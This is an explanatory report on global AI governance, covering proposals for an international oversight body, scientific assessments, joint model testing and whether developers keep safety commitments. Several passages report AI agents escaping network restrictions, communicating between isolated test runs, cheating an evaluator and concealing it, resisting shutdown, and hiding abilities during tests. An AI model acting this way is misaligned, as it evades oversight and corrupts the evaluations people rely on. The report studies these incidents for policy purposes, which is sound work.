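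Støre hopes that both the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency will take up the Call for Control, because he finds those groups more focused than the UN. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its leaders work by consensus. Britain was not a first signatory of either appeal. Staying neutral may make it a more acceptable chair, though it also means Burnham has not publicly committed to the institution Støre wants.

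### What the proposed institution would have to do

The Call for Control, in a single sentence, urges UN members to "explore creating" a body that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The body would need far more power for some of these tasks than for others.

Setting standards would require the least of an international body. A small technical staff could draft a common test for cyberattack ability, consult developers and governments, and publish the result. Countries could then write it into law or ignore it. The staff would have to revise the test every few months, since a test that was difficult in March may be easy for newer models by July. Governments would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a political question.

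Verification needs much more, even for a simple rule that no developer may release a model before it passes an agreed test. An inspector has to find out that the model exists, examine it with its safeguards switched off, and check that the released version is the one that passed. The last step is technically possible because a computer can calculate a short fingerprint from the file of weights, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. But someone still has to confirm that the servers are running that file, and each update to the model would need a new check.

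The word "enable" doesn't specify who would do this. The institution might send its own inspectors into data centres, or it might only approve testing methods and train national testers, which would be much easier for the United States and China to accept. A government that joined because it wanted international inspectors could be very disappointed if the institution only approved methods and trained testers.

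Convening states when a model crosses a threshold requires somebody to measure the model and report the result. Suppose governments agree to meet whenever a model completes a certain simulated cyberattack in at least half of its attempts, and a new model's true success rate is 60 per cent. If testers run ten attempts, the result will fall below half by chance about one time in six, and nobody will call the meeting. With 50 attempts the risk falls to about one in 17, but the testing takes five times as long. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the dangerous models but also cause more false alarms.

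The states could then agree to delay the release, give hospitals and power companies time to repair weak points, or limit access to vetted users. Only the state with authority over the developer could enforce a delay. Criminals and foreign spies might also learn from a public meeting which model was worth stealing. The institution would therefore need confidential procedures, although secrecy would make it harder for the public to trust what it did.

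### Is the International Atomic Energy Agency a good model?

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb prefers something similar within the UN, but told Politico that governments should keep their options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN.

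The IAEA opened in 1957. Its inspectors mainly check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. They compare a plant's records with the material on site, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples. They are tracking a physical material, and about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, is roughly enough for one bomb.

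Their right to inspect comes from agreements with each state. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material in return for access to civilian technology. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council. The system has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while under inspection, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. After the discovery in Iraq, governments drew up stronger inspection rules, but those apply only in countries that accept them.

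Model weights are harder to inspect than uranium. A thief can copy them without removing the original, so a camera at the door would not detect the theft. A model can also become more capable after inspectors have seen it. Computing power is more like uranium, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count chips and look for large data centres from space. They would still have to work out what the chips were being used for, and developers would resist showing them trade secrets.

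The politics are harder still. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty need not open their weapons programmes to inspection, and the IAEA inspects only some of the civilian sites they volunteer. Most of its inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya closely and mostly leave alone the United States and China, which have nearly all the models worth inspecting.

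The IAEA also has limited power to prevent nuclear accidents. It publishes safety standards and sends experts to review reactors when governments invite them, but each country regulates the safety of its own plants. An AI agent that escapes during a test is more like a reactor accident than a secret weapons programme. An AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would therefore have little power over the incidents that led to the Call for Control.

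Carney has spoken to other leaders about a different model, a "technology stability" board for AI, Karadeglija reports. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. G20 leaders created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It is not based on a treaty and cannot give banks orders, but every year it lists the banks whose failure would most damage the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital.

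A similar board for AI could list the models that cross a capability threshold and leave each government to impose extra duties on their developers. Britain could propose it to the G20 without waiting for a treaty. But the financial board's members include regulators with real power over banks, and the United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI. G20 leaders also acted in 2009 because they had just been through a financial crisis. The Hugging Face attack frightened governments but did them no comparable harm.

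### What a negotiated treaty kept and lost

Governments have already negotiated one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members joined the talks, which lasted about two years after preparatory work. The EU, Britain, Norway and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day.

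The convention still requires countries that ratify it to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its life cycle. They must assess and reduce risks, let people challenge harmful uses, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Unlike a summit declaration, the convention creates duties in international law. It also has a conference of the parties, where governments report on what they have done and discuss problems.

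The main obligations cover public authorities and private firms working for them. Each country chooses whether to apply the same obligations to other private firms or take "other appropriate measures". Several non-European governments, including the United States, had pressed for this flexibility. Campaigners complained that it left the companies causing most of the concern with the weakest duties.

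Governments also protected their own secrets by leaving national defence out of the convention and making it optional for activities that protect national security. Research on systems not yet in use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply if an agent escaped during testing and entered a hospital's computers, but probably not if developers tested a model badly and kept it contained.

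The convention has no inspectors or fines. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it, and signing does not oblige them to do so. The negotiators were mainly democracies, and most already protected the rights under discussion, yet they gave up firm duties on companies to keep the United States involved. A treaty on frontier AI would also need China, and would have to cover private development, research before release and some national security work, all of which this convention leaves out.

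### Would it be better to enforce existing law?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the Call for Control is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He told the news agency whose report cash.ch published as *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European legislation and the laws against hacking, and to make developers liable. He says the reckless behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

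The usual reply, that national law cannot reach foreign developers, is a good one for Kenya but weak for the EU and the United States, the authorities Spielkamp names. Kenyan prosecutors could charge an American executive over an attack on a Kenyan bank, but they would need the United States to hand over the suspect and the evidence. The European Commission can already fine American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, and American prosecutors can question developers in California without anyone's permission.

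He probably expects too much from existing laws, though. American hacking law mostly punishes people who intend to break into a computer, and an engineer whose agent escaped by accident may not have intended that. The EU AI Act may not cover the tests that agents have escaped from. Civil claims for negligence look more promising, because a victim would need to prove carelessness rather than intent. But a court can award damages only after someone has suffered a loss.

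Enforcement and negotiation do not have to compete, since different officials would do the work. But leaders may sign an appeal and feel they have dealt with the problem. Von der Leyen signed the Call for Control and also leads the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. The German, Spanish and Irish leaders who signed could support a larger budget for the Commission's AI Office. That would do more in the next year than a new UN institution could.

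Not all treaties take years. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, and other countries first learned of the accident when workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention, negotiated through the IAEA, that requires countries to warn others about nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. It took effect the following month. The convention is narrow and gives nobody the right to inspect or close a reactor, but the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on the first day, during the Cold War. A similar duty to warn about escaped AI agents would give Kenya a right to the alerts that the United States and China have so far promised only to each other.

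## How do governments build shared evidence and shared tests?

A warning about an escaped AI agent helps a government only if its officials can judge how serious the danger is. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Governments have therefore used their meetings to start two kinds of technical work that continue after the meetings end: scientists assess the evidence about AI, and government institutes test models together.

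### Two assessments of the science

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel | Climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at Bletchley | UN General Assembly | Two UN agencies, in 1988 |
| Who writes it | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts | Hundreds of volunteer scientists |
| Who has the final say | The experts | The experts | Governments approve the summary, with the authors present |
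| How often | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on urgent subjects | A full assessment roughly every six or seven years |

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, had contributions from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Governments and organisations nominated people to an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the writers decided what to publish. The report came out in early February, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

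The UN Scientific Panel has a more formal mandate. Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They work in universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, as Minkara notes on the site of the UN's Washington office. All have promised not to take instructions from any government. UN officials run the secretariat, but the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or services.

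The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, said a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Members did not have to agree with every point. They left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, which allowed the report to come out sooner but meant fewer people had checked it for mistakes.

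The UN sent the report to all its member states. The Panel had an hour to present it on the first morning of the Global Dialogue, according to the programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That was only five days after publication, so few delegations can have studied it closely. The next report will inform the second Dialogue in May 2027.

### The vote on the Panel's members

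The General Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States requested one on the Panel's members. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 members did not record a vote, so the 117 in favour made up about 60 per cent of the UN's membership.

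The American delegate objected to the Panel as a whole, calling it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. China wanted the Panel to make capacity-building central to its work.

Britain voted in favour and made the most useful request, which was for the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Such rules would partly answer *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026), which argues that the Panel's claims to independence need more support. McNeil also thinks that many of the Panel's questions, such as how countries should attract investment in computing power, are political. He is right about investment, where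 the answer depends on what a country wants, but whether an AI agent broke out of a test is much closer to a question of fact.

### What they concluded about severe risks

Both assessments found reason to worry about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The UN Scientific Panel reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With help from advanced models, the Firefox browser's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for the same bugs. The Panel relied partly on Anthropic's own publications for its evidence on cyberattacks.

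The Panel found that AI was gradually reducing the expertise needed to make and use dangerous organisms, but it listed biological and chemical weapons among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Bengio and colleagues similarly reported that developers could not rule out that their models would help a novice make such weapons. The Panel did not consider state weapons programmes because its mandate excludes military AI.

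The Panel wrote in July that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the Panel made it the subject of its first thematic brief.

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It reports that between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps.

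Woodward and Rogoyski would blame the people who failed to contain the agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI agreed that OpenAI had neglected basic security, but was more concerned about how developers train agents. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel warned that current methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and conceal what they did.

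The two explanations lead to different remedies. If poor security was the whole problem, developers can fix it with better barriers and monitoring. If training produced the unwanted goal, a more capable agent may be better at getting past those barriers. The Panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, makes this distinction between incompetence and misalignment, in which a system consistently works towards a goal its user did not want. More capable systems usually make fewer mistakes, but any misalignment in them is more dangerous.

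One incident is not enough to estimate how often this will happen, and the Panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the testing organisation METR, and earlier research. The press release nevertheless claims that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a strong conclusion to draw mainly from one company's tests. It is much easier to defend the narrower finding that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones.

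The brief's assessment differs from that of Bengio and colleagues, who thought current systems incapable of causing loss of control, but they wrote before the attack and used a narrower definition. Their definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. The Panel's definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents fit the first definition poorly, because people did stop them, but come closer to the second. A government that quotes either assessment should say which definition it is using.

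### Would government approval help?

*The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) suggests thinking of the Panel as "an IPCC for AI". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also reviews existing research and leaves decisions to governments, but it gives governments much more control over the result. After its scientists write a long report, delegates from member countries spend about a week approving a summary line by line. The scientists attend and can reject changes that contradict the research.

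This process makes the summary hard for governments to disown, because a minister whose delegates approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists. It also gives negotiators agreed facts to start from. The first IPCC report, published in 1990, did this for climate negotiators and helped lead to the UN climate convention, which governments adopted two years later.

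Approval takes time, and delegates can remove inconvenient material. In 2014, they cut figures showing emissions by country income group from one summary. Even a report on a single question can take years. Governments asked for one on 1.5 degrees of warming in December 2015 and approved its summary in October 2018.

AI would change greatly in three years at its recent pace. The UN Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, systems could complete tasks about 35 times as long after three years. Even a yearly report would quickly become outdated, because the tasks would become three to eight times as long between editions.

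No government or UN body has to approve the Panel's findings, so the Panel could publish its brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Under the IPCC's consensus rules, American delegates could have held up every sentence about an American company. The drawback of skipping government approval is that the United States, which voted against the Panel's members, has never accepted anything they wrote.

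As a compromise, governments could approve only a short list of definitions and methods every few years, while scientists remain free to publish findings. Agreeing on a definition of "loss of control" would be slow, but it should stay current longer than a list of what models can do.

### Do two assessments duplicate or check each other?

The two assessments overlap a great deal on severe risks. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Scientific Panel cites his earlier report. Both teams review published research and depend on what developers disclose. If a company hid a dangerous result, both would probably miss it, and their agreement would make the mistake more convincing.

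The International AI Safety Report and the Panel have different audiences and subjects. The Report deals with the risks of general-purpose AI, whereas the Panel also covers health, farming, jobs and languages. The UN published the Panel's executive summary in six languages. Every member state could vote on the Panel's members, which may matter to governments that did not take part in the summits. The Panel includes American, Chinese and Russian scientists, so its agreement on loss of control is harder to dismiss as the view of one bloc.

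The International AI Safety Report and the Panel's report would check each other better if their authors overlapped less and if they published a joint list of their disagreements. Having two reports also protects against losing one. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summits, whose hosts have lost interest in severe risk, while the Panel needs donors and the General Assembly's continued support.

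### The network of institutes

AI safety institutes can add new evidence because they run their own tests. After the Seoul summit, governments linked their institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. The United States was the first chair.

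The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names. Britain coordinates the renamed network.

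*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says the network now concentrates on the science behind testing, partly to "build trust and support confident adoption". That aim is less urgent than preventing a catastrophe, but governments need sound measurements for both. The new name may also make it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that members have since met in Seoul and published a guide to good practice.

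Members have run three joint tests.

| Results presented | What they tested | Tasks | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model | Academic knowledge, sticking to the facts in a given text, and several languages | Small differences in method can change a score |
| Paris, February 2025 | Two open-weight models, in ten languages | Refusing requests that involve crime, privacy, copyright or getting around safeguards | Safeguards vary with the language and the type of harm |
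| Vancouver, July 2025 | Open and closed models acting as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Testers need to examine how an agent reached its result |

In the pilot, members compared their methods and ran the model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Moonshot is unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name. The members treated the lessons about method as more important than the scores.

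*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. It covered ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, and used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. People and another AI model both judged the answers, and they did not always agree. Testers increasingly use AI judges to save time, but a judge that misreads Telugu could make an unsafe model look safe.

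Members turned to testing agents in the third exercise. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's three subjects. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. Again, the main purpose was to improve the tests, not to rank the models.

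UK AISI lists nine members that took part in the third exercise, and the United States is not among them. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names the participants in the second exercise, and the United States is not among those either. American institutes may have helped in other ways, but a shared method is less useful if the government with authority over most frontier developers does not help to develop it.

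### Why the same model gets different scores

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing a simulated cyberattack each time it tries. One institute gives it a single attempt and reports a success rate of 30 per cent. Another gives it five attempts and counts the task as completed if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 per cent. Both methods are valid, but the first measures how reliable the model is, while the second is more relevant to assessing the risk from a criminal who can keep trying.

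Scores also depend on the wording of the instructions, how long the model may work, which tools it can use and whether its safeguards are on. A translator may make a forbidden request sound more innocent in French than in English. Institutes may also disagree on whether a polite but useless answer counts as a refusal. The UN Scientific Panel therefore argues that testers should assess the whole system, including its tools, users and surroundings, rather than the model alone.

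The model itself can make a comparison unreliable. If its training data included the answers to a public test, it may do well from memory but fail on new questions. The Panel also warns that some models can recognise when someone is testing them, and might hide a dangerous ability. Two institutes using the same method could then get the same low score and both underestimate what the model can do.

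These differences matter for any agreement to convene states when a model reaches a capability threshold. With a threshold of one half, only the second institute in the cyberattack example would call a meeting. Governments need to agree on the number of attempts and the permitted tools as well as the threshold.

### Testing by permission

Institutes can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, which helps explain why such models suited the first two joint exercises. Only the developer of a closed model can provide an unreleased version, switch off the safeguards or let testers examine its internal workings. The Panel gives the example of a tool that reads a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. Outsiders cannot use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

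Laws require some disclosure, and the European Commission can now demand access, but elsewhere testing usually depends on an agreement. The Panel found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

An institute that needs a developer's consent to test its next model also has a reason to be tactful in what it publishes about the current one. Signatories of the Paris Call have promised a public store of results, which would let outsiders compare tests but cannot include tests that developers never allowed.

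### Have governments used the evidence?

Some developers have acted on institutes' findings. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that American government testers had found a way for attackers to take over its ChatGPT agent, and that it had fixed the weakness within one business day. The testers worked directly with OpenAI, outside the network's joint exercises, and the decision to make the fix was OpenAI's.

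Government decisions that clearly rest on the assessments or joint tests are much harder to find. Guterres has pointed to the UN Scientific Panel as a source of evidence on AI's risks and encouraged developers and safety institutes to work with it, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). He can use the panel's work to persuade governments but has no power to regulate developers.

The brief on loss of control came out on the same day as the Call for Control, but the timing alone doesn't show that the brief led to the Call. Støre had already been contacting other leaders about the dangers for weeks, and the signatories must have agreed on their text beforehand. Some of them may have known the findings in advance, and the brief may have strengthened their case.

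There is clearer evidence that governments have set the science aside. Bengio's team published its first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the next edition shortly before the New Delhi summit. Both hosts had the report in time, but neither summit's text dealt with severe risk.

The influence of the two assessments is hard to trace, partly because neither makes policy recommendations. A minister who orders more testing after reading one may never mention it, so some influence could go unrecorded. The joint tests are limited in a different way because they were exercises in testing methods and were not designed to decide whether a particular model was safe to release.

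The European Commission could most easily connect shared testing to a binding decision, because its AI Office both belongs to the network and enforces the law. If the Office used a testing method that nine governments had tried together, a developer would find it harder to argue that it was arbitrary.

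## Do companies keep the promises they make to governments?

Outside the European Union, governments that want developers to test or withhold a model usually have to rely on the developers' promises. Companies made the most detailed of these promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Most of the large American developers have since published a safety framework, which was the easiest promise to check. Fewer have published one that covers everything they promised, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a company follows its own framework.

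### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies adopted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The British government added more names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and the total is now 20.

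Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It also promised to explain how it would stay below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not bring the risk back down, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". Before the Paris summit, it would publish a safety framework showing how it was meeting these commitments.

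But the text leaves companies a lot of room. Each one chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Its approach may also "evolve", as long as it announces and explains the changes.

### Who published a framework?

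In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted only four companies with a framework. METR, which helped popularise these frameworks, kept a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A month after the Paris deadline, the list named seven signatories that had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves eleven companies that had done what they promised.

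NVIDIA published its framework later, so METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the latest full count, listed twelve signatories with frameworks in December 2025, or 60 per cent. Seven frameworks appeared in the six months around the deadline and only one in the next nine, which suggests the deadline made a difference. But xAI's, one of the seven, was still a draft.

The six companies without any framework were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted, but also the French company Mistral, which missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July. Mistral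 has signed the EU's code of practice, so it may have given the Commission an unpublished framework.

Some of these companies could argue that their models are no longer advanced enough to count as frontier AI. Under the definition in the Seoul text, that is a fair defence for not meeting the duties that apply to particular models. It is a weaker excuse for not publishing a framework, because each company had already agreed to publish one by a deadline.

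### Do the frameworks contain what companies promised?

METR checked the twelve frameworks and found that nine set thresholds based on what a model can do, nine described conditions for halting deployment, and eight described conditions for halting development. Only six described conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nineteen months after the Seoul summit and ten months after the deadline, fewer than a third of the signatories had published conditions for both parts of their promise not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous.

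This count shows only that a clause exists, and a clause can be very weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the same twelve documents much more closely. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each document from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is in charge. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

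The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8. No company scored as much as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, because companies used words like "severe" that an outsider cannot measure. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best clause on each subject from its rivals would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without waiting for new science.

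These scores measure the frameworks against a higher standard than the Seoul text sets, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company broke 82 per cent of its promises. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded safety frameworks as one of six subjects, without fixed weights for the indicators.

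| Seoul signatory | Framework published? | Conditions for halting, METR, December 2025 | Stelling and colleagues' score | Future of Life Institute's grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Development and deployment | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Development and deployment | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | Development and deployment | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Development and deployment | 20% | C |
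| xAI | Yes | Deployment only | 16% | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | None | Not scored | D− |
| Mistral AI | No | None | Not scored | F |

The two assessments agree on the top two companies, although they used different methods and Anthropic rewrote its framework between them. They also suggest that signing alone means little. Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments and has no published framework, but it received the same D− as Zhipu, which did sign.

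### Do companies follow their frameworks?

The evidence is thinnest on this question. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it is often unclear whether companies follow their published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. But Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to a survey.

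It can be hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. In one survey answer, OpenAI said that outside testing had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before deploying it, but does not specify whether giving it to thousands of employees counts as deployment. If it doesn't, OpenAI complied with the text, even though a dangerous model could do serious damage from inside the company.

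The clearest lapse is xAI's. Stelling and colleagues report that the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack ability in xAI's draft framework, and the company left those thresholds out of the final version it released in August. xAI could argue that the draft was not binding, but it had not produced a final version by the deadline.

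### The White House commitments of 2023

An earlier set of promises had similar problems. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included having people try to provoke dangerous behaviour in the companies' models, protecting model weights from theft, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

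In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

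The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13, although Apple had signed only five months earlier. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the largest developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. The Forum's members may have taken the promises more seriously, or they may just publish more.

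Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the others met more than two of the three indicators. The best result, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated audio and images, was inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically.

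Wang and colleagues gave a full point for sufficient public evidence that a company had taken a step, whereas Stelling and colleagues graded how closely a written policy matched demanding industrial standards. The 53 per cent average therefore does not show that companies kept the White House commitments better than the Seoul ones.

Many of the White House promises were hard to judge because their wording was vague. One was to work on "protecting children", and Meta earned the point by working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, promises that fit each company's business, and a public report six months after signing. The Seoul commitments improved on the earlier ones by specifying a document and a deadline. The White House accord of September 2026 adds an external auditor, but this will help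 the public only if somebody publishes the auditor's findings.

### Did Google break its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it the company's most capable model yet. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that the model had come out without a model card. Google had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report on every major new model that was more powerful than the best then available.

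On 28 April, more than a month after the release, Google added 17 pages on specific safety tests, according to TIME. The tests had found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, but none that Google considered dangerous yet. Google wrote that outside testers had also examined the model, but it did not name them.

In an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians then accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the letter on 29 August. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, wrote that the release set "a dangerous precedent". They also objected that Google had not disclosed whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts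 such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

Google probably did not break the literal terms of the Seoul text. It had to assess the model before release, and nobody has shown that it didn't. It had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so it would have a defence even if the institute received the model late. Google also promised to be open about how it carried out the commitments, but the text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

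The complaint is stronger on two other points. The Seoul companies also promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, and a reference to unnamed testers is a poor explanation. The White House pledge supports the complaint even more strongly, because it was specifically about reports on new models, and a report that arrives a month late cannot help the people who used the model in the meantime.

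The letter did get some information out of Google. The parliamentarians had no power to demand it, but they could point to the commitment the company had signed. It still took five months from the model's release to learn that the British institute had seen it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, the original version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

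The company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It is reasoning like a state that expects its rival to race. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and influence, and someone else may build the dangerous model anyway.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added requirements for the company to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review of some reports. It sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

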